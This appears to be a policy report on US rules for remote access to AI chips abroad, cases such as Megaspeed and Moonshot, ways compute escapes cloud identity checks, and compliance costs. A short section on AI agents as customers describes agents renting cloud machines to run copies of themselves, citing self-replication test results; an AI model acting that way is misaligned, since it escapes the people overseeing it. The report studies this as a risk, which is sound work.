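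Data centres that were already above the threshold before the rule was published have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that expects to replace or add to its chips, but much less so for one that has all the chips it wants. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, four weeks before the licence deadline, so operators will probably have to apply before they know whether the Bureau will change the threshold.

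Morrison Foerster also warn that the rule contains "contestable" statements about whether earlier data centre projects with remote Chinese customers were legal. Operators could rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when they accepted those customers. If the Bureau now judges past rentals more strictly, an operator that applies for a licence may also be giving it evidence about them.

### The exemption for recommender systems

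The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products an online shop displays or which posts a social network shows first. The Bureau justifies the exemption by saying that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption could be very valuable to large Chinese retailers and social media companies that operate abroad.

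It is also the part of the rule that depends most on knowing the customer's workload. A Chinese retailer could order 5,000 networked H100s for a recommender system, and the same chips could train a language model with about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The order would look the same either way, and telemetry might not show which one the customer was running, because recommender systems need training too.

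A customer that switched from recommendations to a language model would lose the exemption, and the provider would need a licence to continue the rental. The provider therefore has a strong reason to ask for a detailed declaration and to ask again during the rental. If it never asks, the Bureau could treat its ignorance as deliberate.

### A tenant in Malaysia wants more chips

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre with 2,000 H100s. One of its tenants is registered in Kuala Lumpur but belongs to a company headquartered in Shenzhen. The tenant uses 500 H100s to train a language model and asks for 500 more.

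This is a realistic setting. ABC News reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which is different from renting out chips that stay in those data centres.

The operator first has to establish who owns the tenant. Although the tenant is registered in Malaysia, its Shenzhen parent makes it a covered company. The operator then adds up the computing power. The tenant's 500 chips come to 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but 1,000 chips would come to 15.8 million.

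If the operator has 500 idle H100s, it needs a licence before it assigns them to the tenant. The assignment changes what the chips are used for, even though no chip crosses a border and the operator buys nothing. The operator could assign 250 without a licence, since 750 H100s come to 11.9 million TPP. The tenant might accept the 250 while it waits for the Bureau's decision.

If the operator has to buy the extra chips, the supplier must ask who will use them. The purchase also needs a licence because Malaysia is one of five countries with their own new licence requirement. An American-owned data centre could avoid the Malaysian requirement, but it would still need a licence to give the Chinese-owned tenant 1,000 chips.

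| Tenant's request | Total TPP | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 500 H100s | 7.9 million | No |
| Grow to 750, using chips already in the building | 11.9 million | No |
| Grow to 1,000, using chips already in the building | 15.8 million | Yes, before the operator assigns them |
| Grow to 1,000, using 500 newly imported chips | 15.8 million | Yes, as well as a licence to ship to Malaysia |
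| Keep 1,000 that it has rented since before the rule | 15.8 million | Yes, by 17 February 2027 |
| Grow to 1,000 for an online shop's recommendations, using chips already in the building | 15.8 million | No |

The table assumes that the tenant is the operator's only covered customer. If another Chinese-owned company rented 300 H100s in the same building, the two would already have 12.6 million TPP between them. It is unclear whether the operator should add them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "companies" in its summary, but its description of the licence requirement mentions computing power provided to "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer. A cautious operator would add them together until the Bureau clarifies this.

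The operator must also include any linked data centres. If it runs a second site in Thailand and the two share work and copy data as one system, 500 H100s in each would together exceed the threshold. It can't avoid the licence by assigning the tenant's new chips to the other site.

If the operator ignored all this, American officials would have little direct power over a Malaysian company in Malaysia, but they could cut off its supply of chips or put it on the Entity List. They could also put pressure on the Malaysian government. The department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export controls as possible consequences.

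### Data centres in the United States

The rule almost certainly doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, although it refers to data centres "wherever located". All three kinds of transaction that can require a licence take place abroad or cross a border, and sending a chip from Texas to Virginia does neither. The Bureau's summary also refers to "overseas" data centres, and its background section gives the aim as controlling computing power "located in foreign data centers". "Wherever located" therefore most likely means in any foreign country, including close allies.

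The Shenzhen company's subsidiary could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence under section 744.24, if no other restriction applied. Norvale's order for 4,000 H100s is also far above the threshold. But even if a Chinese company turned out to control Norvale, the new rule would apply only if the chips were abroad.

This gap is partly defensible because American authorities can search a domestic data centre, demand its records or order it to stop serving a customer much more easily than they can in Malaysia. But they would first need to know that there was something to look for, and US law has no general requirement for providers to identify their customers. The Bureau mainly worries that covered companies could use American chips to train and run models for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks, and those models would be just as dangerous if they were trained in the United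 States.

It is less clear how the rule treats an American data centre linked to a foreign one. The threshold counts linked sites together, so a provider that serves a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Virginia and 400 in Singapore might exceed the threshold when it ships chips to Singapore. Morrison Foerster's description of linked sites does not settle this, and American cloud companies could sensibly ask about it during the comment period.

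### Five more countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the department sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. This requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Chips going to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the shipper files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

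For a Malaysian cloud company, the country requirement may be the larger burden. The company needs permission for each new supply of advanced chips, while a nearby American competitor can import the same chips and report them. Another provision tightens checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for designers in restricted countries.

Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. Industry and allied governments protested against the Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration never enforced it. The repeal removes the worldwide licence requirement for chips, which would have placed countries in different tiers, and the export category covering the weights of some trained models.

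Without that category, the department no longer has a control that would have complemented the new one. Section 744.24 applies only to the computing power, so a Chinese-owned company with 750 rented H100s can train a small model in Malaysia and copy it to China. The department could attach conditions about trained models to individual licences, as it did in its January 2026 policy on selling chips to China, but a company below the threshold doesn't need a licence.

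### How people reacted

Some early comments were about who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen the Bureau issue a rule it did not write, according to Stan. The Bureau must now interpret and enforce a long, technical text that others drafted, so companies may find it harder to get quick answers to questions such as how to add up customers.

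The Commerce Department had political reasons to issue the rule, since many members of Congress thought its controls had too many gaps. Before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department respond to its critics.

The department issued the 132-page rule without asking for comments first. Johnson cites the American Action Forum, a policy group, as saying that agencies often reserve "interim final" rules like this one for emergencies. The law firm Morrison Foerster expected some of the changes but not others, and it foresees major effects on many industries. It advises data centres, cloud companies and chip designers to review their contracts and customer checks, and to consider raising concerns with the Bureau directly or through trade associations.

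### Licensing the chip to control the grant

For chips already abroad, the rule is close to Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal to oversee computing power at the point of request. The Malaysian operator has to identify its tenant's owners, calculate whether the request crosses a threshold and withhold the extra chips until the government agrees. It can do this before the tenant runs anything, and it needs to know what the tenant will run only for the recommender exemption.

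For new chips, the control often applies before a cloud provider grants computing power to a customer. Nvidia may sell to a data centre that will not have customers for months, so it has to rely on the buyer's plans and promises. An American cloud company that ships chips to its own foreign data centres is better placed because, as both exporter and provider, it can check its own customer records.

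The government also learns less than it would under Egan and Heim's scheme. If the Malaysian operator finds that a customer is French, it can grant 10,000 H100s without telling the Bureau who the customer is. If the customer is Chinese, the operator can avoid filing a licence application by refusing the request or granting no more than 750 H100s. Many operators may prefer a firm limit to a slow application with an uncertain result. The rule would then mostly limit how much computing power Chinese customers get, and would produce few records of what they wanted to build.

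The rule makes these choices because it is meant to deny certain countries computing power that could help their armed forces and intelligence services, not to make AI safer in general. A Chinese-owned company that wants 1,000 H100s abroad to study crop diseases needs a licensed provider, but section 744.24 would not apply to a French company renting 100,000 to build the most dangerous model so far. The Bureau's summary mentions no requirement for safety tests or for a plan to protect the finished model from theft.

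A government that wanted to check for safety could reuse some of the preparation, since overseas providers with large customers now have a reason to trace ownership and count computing power in a common unit. But the legal basis would be hard to reuse because it depends on chips having left the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power there, and giving a customer more chips within the country involves no export, re-export or in-country transfer. Lawler's bill concerns access by foreigners, so a safety check on American developers would need a different law.

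## How do workloads escape the check?

A check at a cloud provider works only if the provider knows who the customer is, can count all the computing power the customer uses, and is subject to the law that requires the check. The customer also has to need a provider. Workloads escape when any of these conditions fails, often without anyone breaking the law.

### What was legal before November 2026

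For several years Chinese companies had little reason to hide, because they could rent Nvidia's best chips in other countries even though they could not buy them. Osawa and Holmes's *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* reported that Google and Microsoft offered such rentals to Chinese customers, including AI start-ups. Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US* reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia chips from Oracle inside the United States.

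In August 2026, the Chinese business magazine Caijing reported in *Risks Are Rising for Chinese Companies Using Southeast Asian Computing Power* that renting chips that stayed abroad did not usually break US law. It listed three things that did: renting restricted chips without a licence while on a US sanctions list, deceiving a provider with a shell company or false documents, and smuggling the chips into China. Because most renting was legal, many Chinese developers trained their models abroad and ran the finished models at home.

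The first item on Caijing's list is debatable. Employees of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company under US sanctions since 2019, told the Financial Times that it rented Nvidia's A100 chips, according to ForkLog's *Media: Chinese AI firms sidestep export controls via cloud computing*. But the Commerce Department did not treat renting out computing capacity as an export at the time.

US officials also distinguish renting from smuggling. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement arm was compiling separate lists of countries with black markets in chips and countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

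### Hidden customers and the Megaspeed case

A customer can hide behind a reseller, a shell company or a nominee (someone who holds shares on another person's behalf). The inquiries into Megaspeed show how hard it can be to find out who is behind an order. Megaspeed built data centres in Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

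Megaspeed was a little-known offshoot of a Chinese gaming business until 2023, when it changed its name. It then had two new owners within a year (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). The second was Swiftdata, a newly formed Singaporean company. The same Singaporean is the sole director of both companies, and reporters who visited Swiftdata's registered address found an interior design firm. Megaspeed also had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). None of this is illegal, but a supplier that checked only the company register would have found a Singaporean firm with a Singaporean owner and director.

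According to a Bloomberg figure that Liang cites, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware by November 2025, which made it Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, $4.6 billion would buy about 115,000 chips.

Reuters later reviewed internal records of $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, some with a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The total is a poor measure of chips delivered because it combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, as The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains. The Alibaba subsidiary, Apex, had agreements for computing capacity through 2028. Its deposits totaled $3.6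 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*.

Renting Alibaba chips located outside China was probably legal at the time. The deposits make this less clear, because a customer that pays billions in advance and reserves capacity for years is much like a buyer, and a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to buy the chips. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, Alibaba called "groundless" a New York Times report on its use of Megaspeed's chips and the company's own links to a laboratory with military ties.

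The more serious allegation is that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four related companies on the Entity List. In the official filing, the department cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Singapore is still investigating the company. It also investigated a former executive, Alice Huang, but found no basis for prosecuting her, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

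Checks on beneficial owners would have required Megaspeed's suppliers to look beyond Swiftdata. A duty on resellers, like the one in the Commerce Department's 2024 draft, would have required Megaspeed to identify its own customers. Neither would catch a nominee with convincing papers or a reseller that lied. Site visits don't necessarily settle the matter either. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Huang in June 2025, but the investigation was still open more than a year later.

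A thief can avoid an identity check by taking over the account of a customer who has already passed it. In 2021, Google's security staff examined 50 compromised machines on Google Cloud and found that attackers had used 86% of them to mine cryptocurrency. Stolen accounts are less useful for training a large model, because cloud providers usually review big quota increases and the real customer eventually sees the bill. Stronger login security and alerts about sudden increases in use would help, but the alerts could miss a thief who used only a few chips in a busy account.

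### Use spread over accounts and providers

A customer can also give its real name but hide how much computing power it uses by spreading the work over many accounts or providers. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a developer splitting a large training run to stay below a legal threshold. But this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few such thresholds have ever been in force and competing providers don't normally compare customer records.

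Using several providers is also normal, and OpenAI does it without being suspected of hiding its workloads. The remote access rule adds up a company's chips across linked data centres, but two unconnected operators could each supply the same Chinese company with an amount below the limit, and neither would need a licence on the basis of its own records.

Ordinary training would be slow if it were split across providers, because the chips would have to exchange their results over the internet. Inference and the answer-generating stage of reinforcement learning are much easier to split because each machine can answer different questions. Developers could therefore move a growing share of their work to separate providers without slowing it down much.

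Pooled reporting, the usual proposal, would let a government agency add up each large customer's use across providers. But if a customer gave each provider a different company name with different apparent owners, the agency would see several small totals and not know that they belonged together. It would also miss use at providers that did not take part, and customers whose use at each provider was too small to report.

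### Providers beyond the law's reach

Several reports have linked Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, to chips outside American control. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusation, according to Stan (2026) in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. Acquiring the servers without a licence would have been illegal, but using somebody else's chips in Thailand would probably have been legal unless Moonshot had deceived the provider.

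In early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at specialist European clouds, which US law did not then prevent (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Four days later, a report described documents, obtained by Bloomberg, in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China, where the United States does not allow their sale. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

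If the documents are genuine, the chips were probably exported illegally before the rental, whoever was responsible. An American identity check could not have stopped the rental, because the chips were already in China. Moonshot would have had only 256 chips, assuming the usual eight per server. If they trained as fast as B200s, they could do about 1.8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, less than a fiftieth of the 10^26 used for the largest models in 2025.

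The remote access rule is meant to cover foreign providers through the American chips they use. It had an effect almost immediately. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia the week the Commerce Department announced it, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia have a strong reason to comply.

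The rule does much less about a provider that already has smuggled chips, and it does not cover Chinese clouds that use Chinese chips. It also leaves out rentals inside the United States, such as ByteDance's reported arrangement with Oracle. A scheme limited to large providers would also miss very small ones. Chinese engineers have reportedly used decentralised rental services, which match customers with many separate GPU owners (Zuhair, *Chinese Engineers Reportedly Accessing NVIDIA's High-End AI Chips*), though this report is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

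An international agreement could require providers everywhere to carry out the same checks. A country that stayed outside the agreement could attract the customers that other countries refused. To close the largest part of this gap, the agreement would have to include China, and China would have to let others verify that its providers carried out the checks.

### Developers with their own chips

A developer that owns its chips doesn't have to ask a cloud provider for them. Google DeepMind and Meta openly use their own chips, and extending the rules to internal use would cover them, but not an owner that hid its chips from the government. In November 2026 prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips.

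Governments could require the owners of large clusters to report them, as the United States did for about a year, and check those reports against chip sales and electricity use. They would probably find a single site with 20,000 chips this way, but several hundred chips in an ordinary building would be much harder to find.

A developer can also benefit from training that someone else has already paid for. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and switching between methods of access to avoid detection. If that is true, Moonshot obtained part of its model's ability by collecting Fable's answers. A cloud provider that counted only the chips Moonshot rented would have missed this. Anthropic would have been better placed to notice because it could see the requests.

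### Training over the internet

Decentralised training spreads one training run over machines in many places, often with different owners. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each group of chips train independently for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes to the model. This reduces the traffic between groups enough for internet connections to handle it, although the model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

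The runs have grown quickly from a very low base. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training took about

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

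Training Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, but probably less than 0.5% of what the largest runs of 2025 used. About 160 H100s in one data centre could do the same work in 90 days at 40% of their top speed. Covenant-72B was also a public project with known organisers, so a government could have learned of it from the announcement.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for leading runs. If both rates continued, a 200-fold gap would close in just under four years. The rates may not continue, because the early projects were tiny and further growth depends on persuading many more people to contribute expensive chips. A company that owned several large data centres could train across them much sooner, but a rule for large owners would cover it.

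Rules could require the organiser of a large decentralised run to report it, even if each participant was too small to be covered. But an organiser who stayed anonymous or worked from a country without such a rule could ignore the requirement. Lowering the threshold until it covered every participant would also bring in universities, hobbyists and thousands of small companies.

### AI agents as customers

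An AI agent might also try to rent computing power for itself, for example to run a copy of its own model. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills an agent would need to do this. The agents tested could often rent and set up cloud machines, but they had difficulty passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. The institute later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests used simplified settings, and the agents of late 2026 are much more capable, so the 2025 failures are weak evidence that an identity check would stop a current agent. A check would still make the attempt harder by requiring a real person or company to vouch for the account. It would not help if the agent used a stolen account, had a human accomplice or already worked for a company with permission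 to order machines.

### How much computing power each gap could carry

The table ranks the gaps by how much computing power could plausibly escape the check through each one. The figures are rough, and the gaps overlap because a smuggled chip may end up with a foreign provider that rents it to a hidden customer.

| Gap | Plausible scale, in H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own chips | Millions | Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI used about 3.2 million at the end of 2025, mostly their own or a parent company's |
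| Providers out of reach | About a million | Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, some of it for their own use |
| Hidden customers and intermediaries | Hundreds of thousands | Megaspeed alone may have imported more than 100,000 chips |
| Use spread over accounts and providers | Thousands to tens of thousands | A guess, with no well-documented case |
| Decentralised training | Hundreds | Covenant-72B needed the equivalent of about 160 H100s for 90 days |
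| Stolen accounts and AI agents | Tens to hundreds | A guess, based on quotas and the chance that someone notices the bill |

Developers' own chips are by far the largest gap, but most of that computing power belongs to well-known companies that a government could regulate directly. The next two gaps are harder to close. Caijing reports that contracted data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. That could power more than a million H100s if all of it were built and used for AI, which is unlikely. The New York Times found that companies with Chinese customers or part-owners had built at least 29 of 85 large data centres across Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand (reported in Faisal, 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*).

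Much of that business was legal and fairly open, so the remote access rule should reduce it. Some customers will probably move from open renting to hidden ownership or to Chinese providers, but nobody can yet say how many. Either route could provide far more computing power today than decentralised training. Decentralised training would matter most if a government wanted to stop much smaller training runs.

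## What do the checks cost, and who should decide to refuse?

Closing the gaps in cloud providers' checks would mean checking more customers, at more providers, and more thoroughly. That would cost money, and more honest customers would wait for computing power or fail to get it. Banks have dealt with both problems for decades, so their record is the best guide to what identity checks cost and achieve.

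### The record in banking

Financial institutions worldwide spent about $274 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, up from $214 billion two years earlier. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, take these figures from an industry survey and warn that the total is hard to measure. Banks and other businesses also sent the US Treasury 3.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2022, up from 1.7 million in 2014 and just over 60,000 in 1996. The number has grown partly because more businesses now have to report, and perhaps also because there is more fraud or better software for finding it. But some of the reports are probably defensive, because regulators can punish a bank for missing a criminal, while the bank risks very little by reporting an innocent customer.

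In *Anti-money laundering*, Pol (2020) gives the harshest assessment, estimating that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times the money recovered. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures: authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, and compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion. Pol cautions that the data are poor and the findings not definitive. Judge and Kashyap cite higher but still tiny estimates of 0.2% from the United Nations and 1.1% from Europol.

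Judge and Kashyap accept that these numbers could be much better, but they don't think the share of money seized is a good measure of success. Nobody knows how much criminal money there is, and a system that frightened most criminals away would have little left to seize. The police also use banks' reports for much more than seizing money. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed more than 5,000 staff at six law enforcement agencies, 72% of respondents had used the reports in existing investigations. The US tax agency's criminal investigators found a related bank filing on the main suspect in more than 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution. But banks also file routine reports on cash transactions above $10,000, and many suspects would have one anyway, which makes the 83% figure weaker evidence.

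Checks also burden honest customers. Banks sometimes drop a whole class of customers instead of judging each one, a practice called de-risking. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking listed small money-transfer firms and charities working in dangerous places among those most affected, and it gave profit as a main reason. An account that earns a bank little may not be worth the cost of checking.

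### Which lessons carry over to compute

A compute check could avoid the worst of the banks' volume problem. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, while Interconnected counted only a handful of clouds that mattered for AI in 2023. There are more now, but even a few dozen providers, each with a few large customers, would produce hundreds of files a year instead of millions, so an official could read every one. This advantage disappears if the rule covers every account, as the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal did for foreign customers.

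Other lessons apply whatever the number of customers:

- **Thresholds age.** Congress set the $10,000 limit for cash reports in 1970 and has never raised it, so inflation has brought in more and more ordinary transactions. Cheaper computing does the same to a compute threshold, only faster.
- **Customers move to where supervision is weak.** US bank regulators examine banks closely, but the tax agency supervises money-transfer businesses, and Judge and Kashyap cite reports that it does so poorly. Small clouds could play the same part.
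- **Specific warnings work better than general ones.** After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Treasury analysed 7,000 reports and found 454 that described transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, officials and other people under sanctions. Most of the 454 cited guidance that the Treasury had recently issued.
- **Secret files leak.** In 2020, journalists obtained more than 2,500 documents from the Treasury's financial crimes unit. A government list of who is training large models, where and on how many chips would be very attractive to spies.

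Success would be hard to measure here too. A scheme that refused nobody might be useless, or it might have deterred every suspicious customer from applying. A government would learn more by testing providers with fake customers and by asking investigators whether they had used the records.

### What Commerce expected to pay

The Commerce Department estimated that its proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year (Federal Register, 2024). The range is so wide mainly because the department did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. It assumed that each company would check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, and that each check would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, at a cost of $39. It lacked the data to estimate the benefits in dollars.

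i2Coalition, a trade group for mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, thought the department's estimates were far too low. Its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) cite a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review and took 31 to 210 days to finish it. The department estimated that a provider would need 80 hours of work, or $9,440, to design its identification program. One of the group's members estimated that a small company would need a year of engineering and more than $1 million to build one.

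The banks' figures are probably too high for most cloud accounts. Fenergo, which ran the survey, sells compliance software, and reviewing a multinational's ownership takes much longer than checking one web developer's passport. But 20 minutes is not enough to trace the five funds behind Norvale. The table shows how much the total cost depends on the cost of each check and the number of customers who need one. It leaves out setup costs, and its last row is an invented example.

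| Customers checked in a year | At $39 each | At $500 each | At $4,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (Commerce's low estimate) | $78,000 | $1 million | $9 million |
| 1,837,000 (Commerce's high estimate) | $72 million | $919 million | $8.3 billion |
| 200 very large AI customers | $7,800 | $100,000 | $900,000 |

A $500 check on a customer who pays $20 a month for a small server would cost the provider more than two years of revenue from that customer. A $4,500 check on Norvale's $43 million order would cost about 0.01% of the order's value, and even a $100,000 investigation by a specialist firm would cost only about 0.2%.

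Fixed costs fall hardest on small providers. The department's high estimate for updating the programs is $72.8 million a year, slightly more than for the checks themselves. The department considered exempting small companies but decided against it because attackers could switch to them.

### What the critics said in 2024

Friedman reports in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* that the department received nearly 500 comments. Many commenters doubted that the checks would work. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that serious hackers would use stolen accounts or false papers. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) also predicted that the rule would be ineffective. i2Coalition cited a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded that identity checks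 were unlikely to reduce abuse. But the committee noted that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the trade-offs, so its conclusion, like the department's, rested on judgement.

Cloud companies also feared losing foreign business. Amazon Web Services warned that the rule could push customers towards foreign clouds or their own, less secure machines (Friedman (2024), in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Voci added that European governments were already favouring local providers and that foreign clouds generally don't verify identity, though Chinese ones must. Microsoft, which had proposed its own version of know-your-customer checks a year earlier, wanted the Commerce Department to collect less data and choose it more carefully (Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

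The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, was more concerned about surveillance. Americans would have to prove their status too, and many would need a passport or green card because a driving licence doesn't show citizenship or permanent residence. Providers would then keep copies to satisfy auditors. CDT worried particularly about journalists and dissidents, and wanted providers to destroy the documents promptly. i2Coalition worried that people in repressive countries who depend on private internet services might lose access if they could not or would not identify themselves.

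The proposal also conflicted with privacy law. The US Stored Communications Act generally prevents cloud companies from giving customers' records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. According to CDT, the duty to report foreign customers who trained large models would have forced providers to break the Act. The duty to keep records would not have done so, but CDT thought that keeping them for two years after an account closed was hard to reconcile with the EU's data protection law, which often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use. BSA (2024), a software trade body whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, suggested 90 days instead.

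### What a high threshold would solve

The usual reply to these objections is to check only very large customers. BSA, which disliked much of the rest of the proposal, suggested limiting the AI reports to foreign customers with access to about 10^26 operations of training compute. It accepted that this would miss powerful smaller models and include some customers who weren't training models at all. It also thought KYC could "play an important role" in AI policy if the government aimed it at the most capable models.

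A high threshold almost completely resolves the complaint about cost. It also resolves most of the surveillance problem, because bloggers and dissidents don't rent as much computing power as 32,500 H100s for three months. The checks would mainly affect directors and owners of large companies. Small providers would mostly be exempt because they don't have enough chips to take any customer over the threshold.

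The risk of losing customers to foreign clouds is harder to address. Few clouds can supply tens of thousands of networked chips, but some of them may be in countries that require no check. For this reason, Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted the AI reports to wait until allies adopted similar rules. CCIA (2024), another technology trade group, proposed limiting the reports to customers from countries of concern. That would protect sales to Europe, but it would leave dangerous models from developers in all other countries without this oversight.

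Raising the threshold would not change the Stored Communications Act, which protects customers' records regardless of how many customers are involved. Congress could change the law, or the government could get the information from someone else. BSA wanted the customer to report directly, as American developers did under President Biden's order. CCIA pointed out that providers often don't know how their customers train or protect their models. If customers reported directly, a provider could hold back the chips until the customer showed a government receipt for the report, without sending the government anything itself.

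A high threshold would miss dangerous models that took less compute to train, and providers would still have to trace the owners of medium-sized accounts to catch customers who split large orders to stay under it. Small providers could reduce their burden by sharing the work. The security think tank IST studied a consortium in which providers could run a joint program against abuse and earn an exemption from the identity checks.

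### When refusing costs more than checking

The US remote access rule has a low threshold of about 760 H100s, and its early costs have come mainly from lost business. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that owners are reselling thousands of Nvidia B300 chips bought for data centres with Chinese tenants. The price of renting a B300 fell about 7% in a month, to $7.19 an hour. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year.

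Even the lower figure is more than 250 times the highest yearly cost the Commerce Department expected from its 2024 proposal. The two aren't strictly comparable, because lost sales are not the same as lost profit and other buyers may take some of the chips. Customers who can still rent chips also benefit from lower prices. Still, people debating whether a check takes 20 minutes or 20 days may be overlooking the larger expense. The main questions about a strict rule are how many sales it prevents and whether preventing them makes anyone safer.

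### Five ways to respond to a doubtful request

A provider with doubts about a customer can do several things short of refusing. The table sets out what each could get wrong.

| Response | Risk if the customer is honest | Risk if the customer is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | The customer hands over sensitive plans or gives up | The questions reveal what to fake |
| Delay the chips | The project misses its deadline or loses its funding | The customer goes to another provider |
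| Report to the government and grant | An innocent company acquires a government file | Training continues while officials read the report |
| Refuse | A legitimate project ends | The customer tries again under another name |
| Grant now and cut off later | The customer loses work or a service that its users need | The customer keeps any model it has already copied elsewhere |

Asking the customer is the cheapest check and usually the best one to start with. A simple explanation resolves many doubts. Norvale, for example, might be able to explain its $43 million with one letter from an investor.

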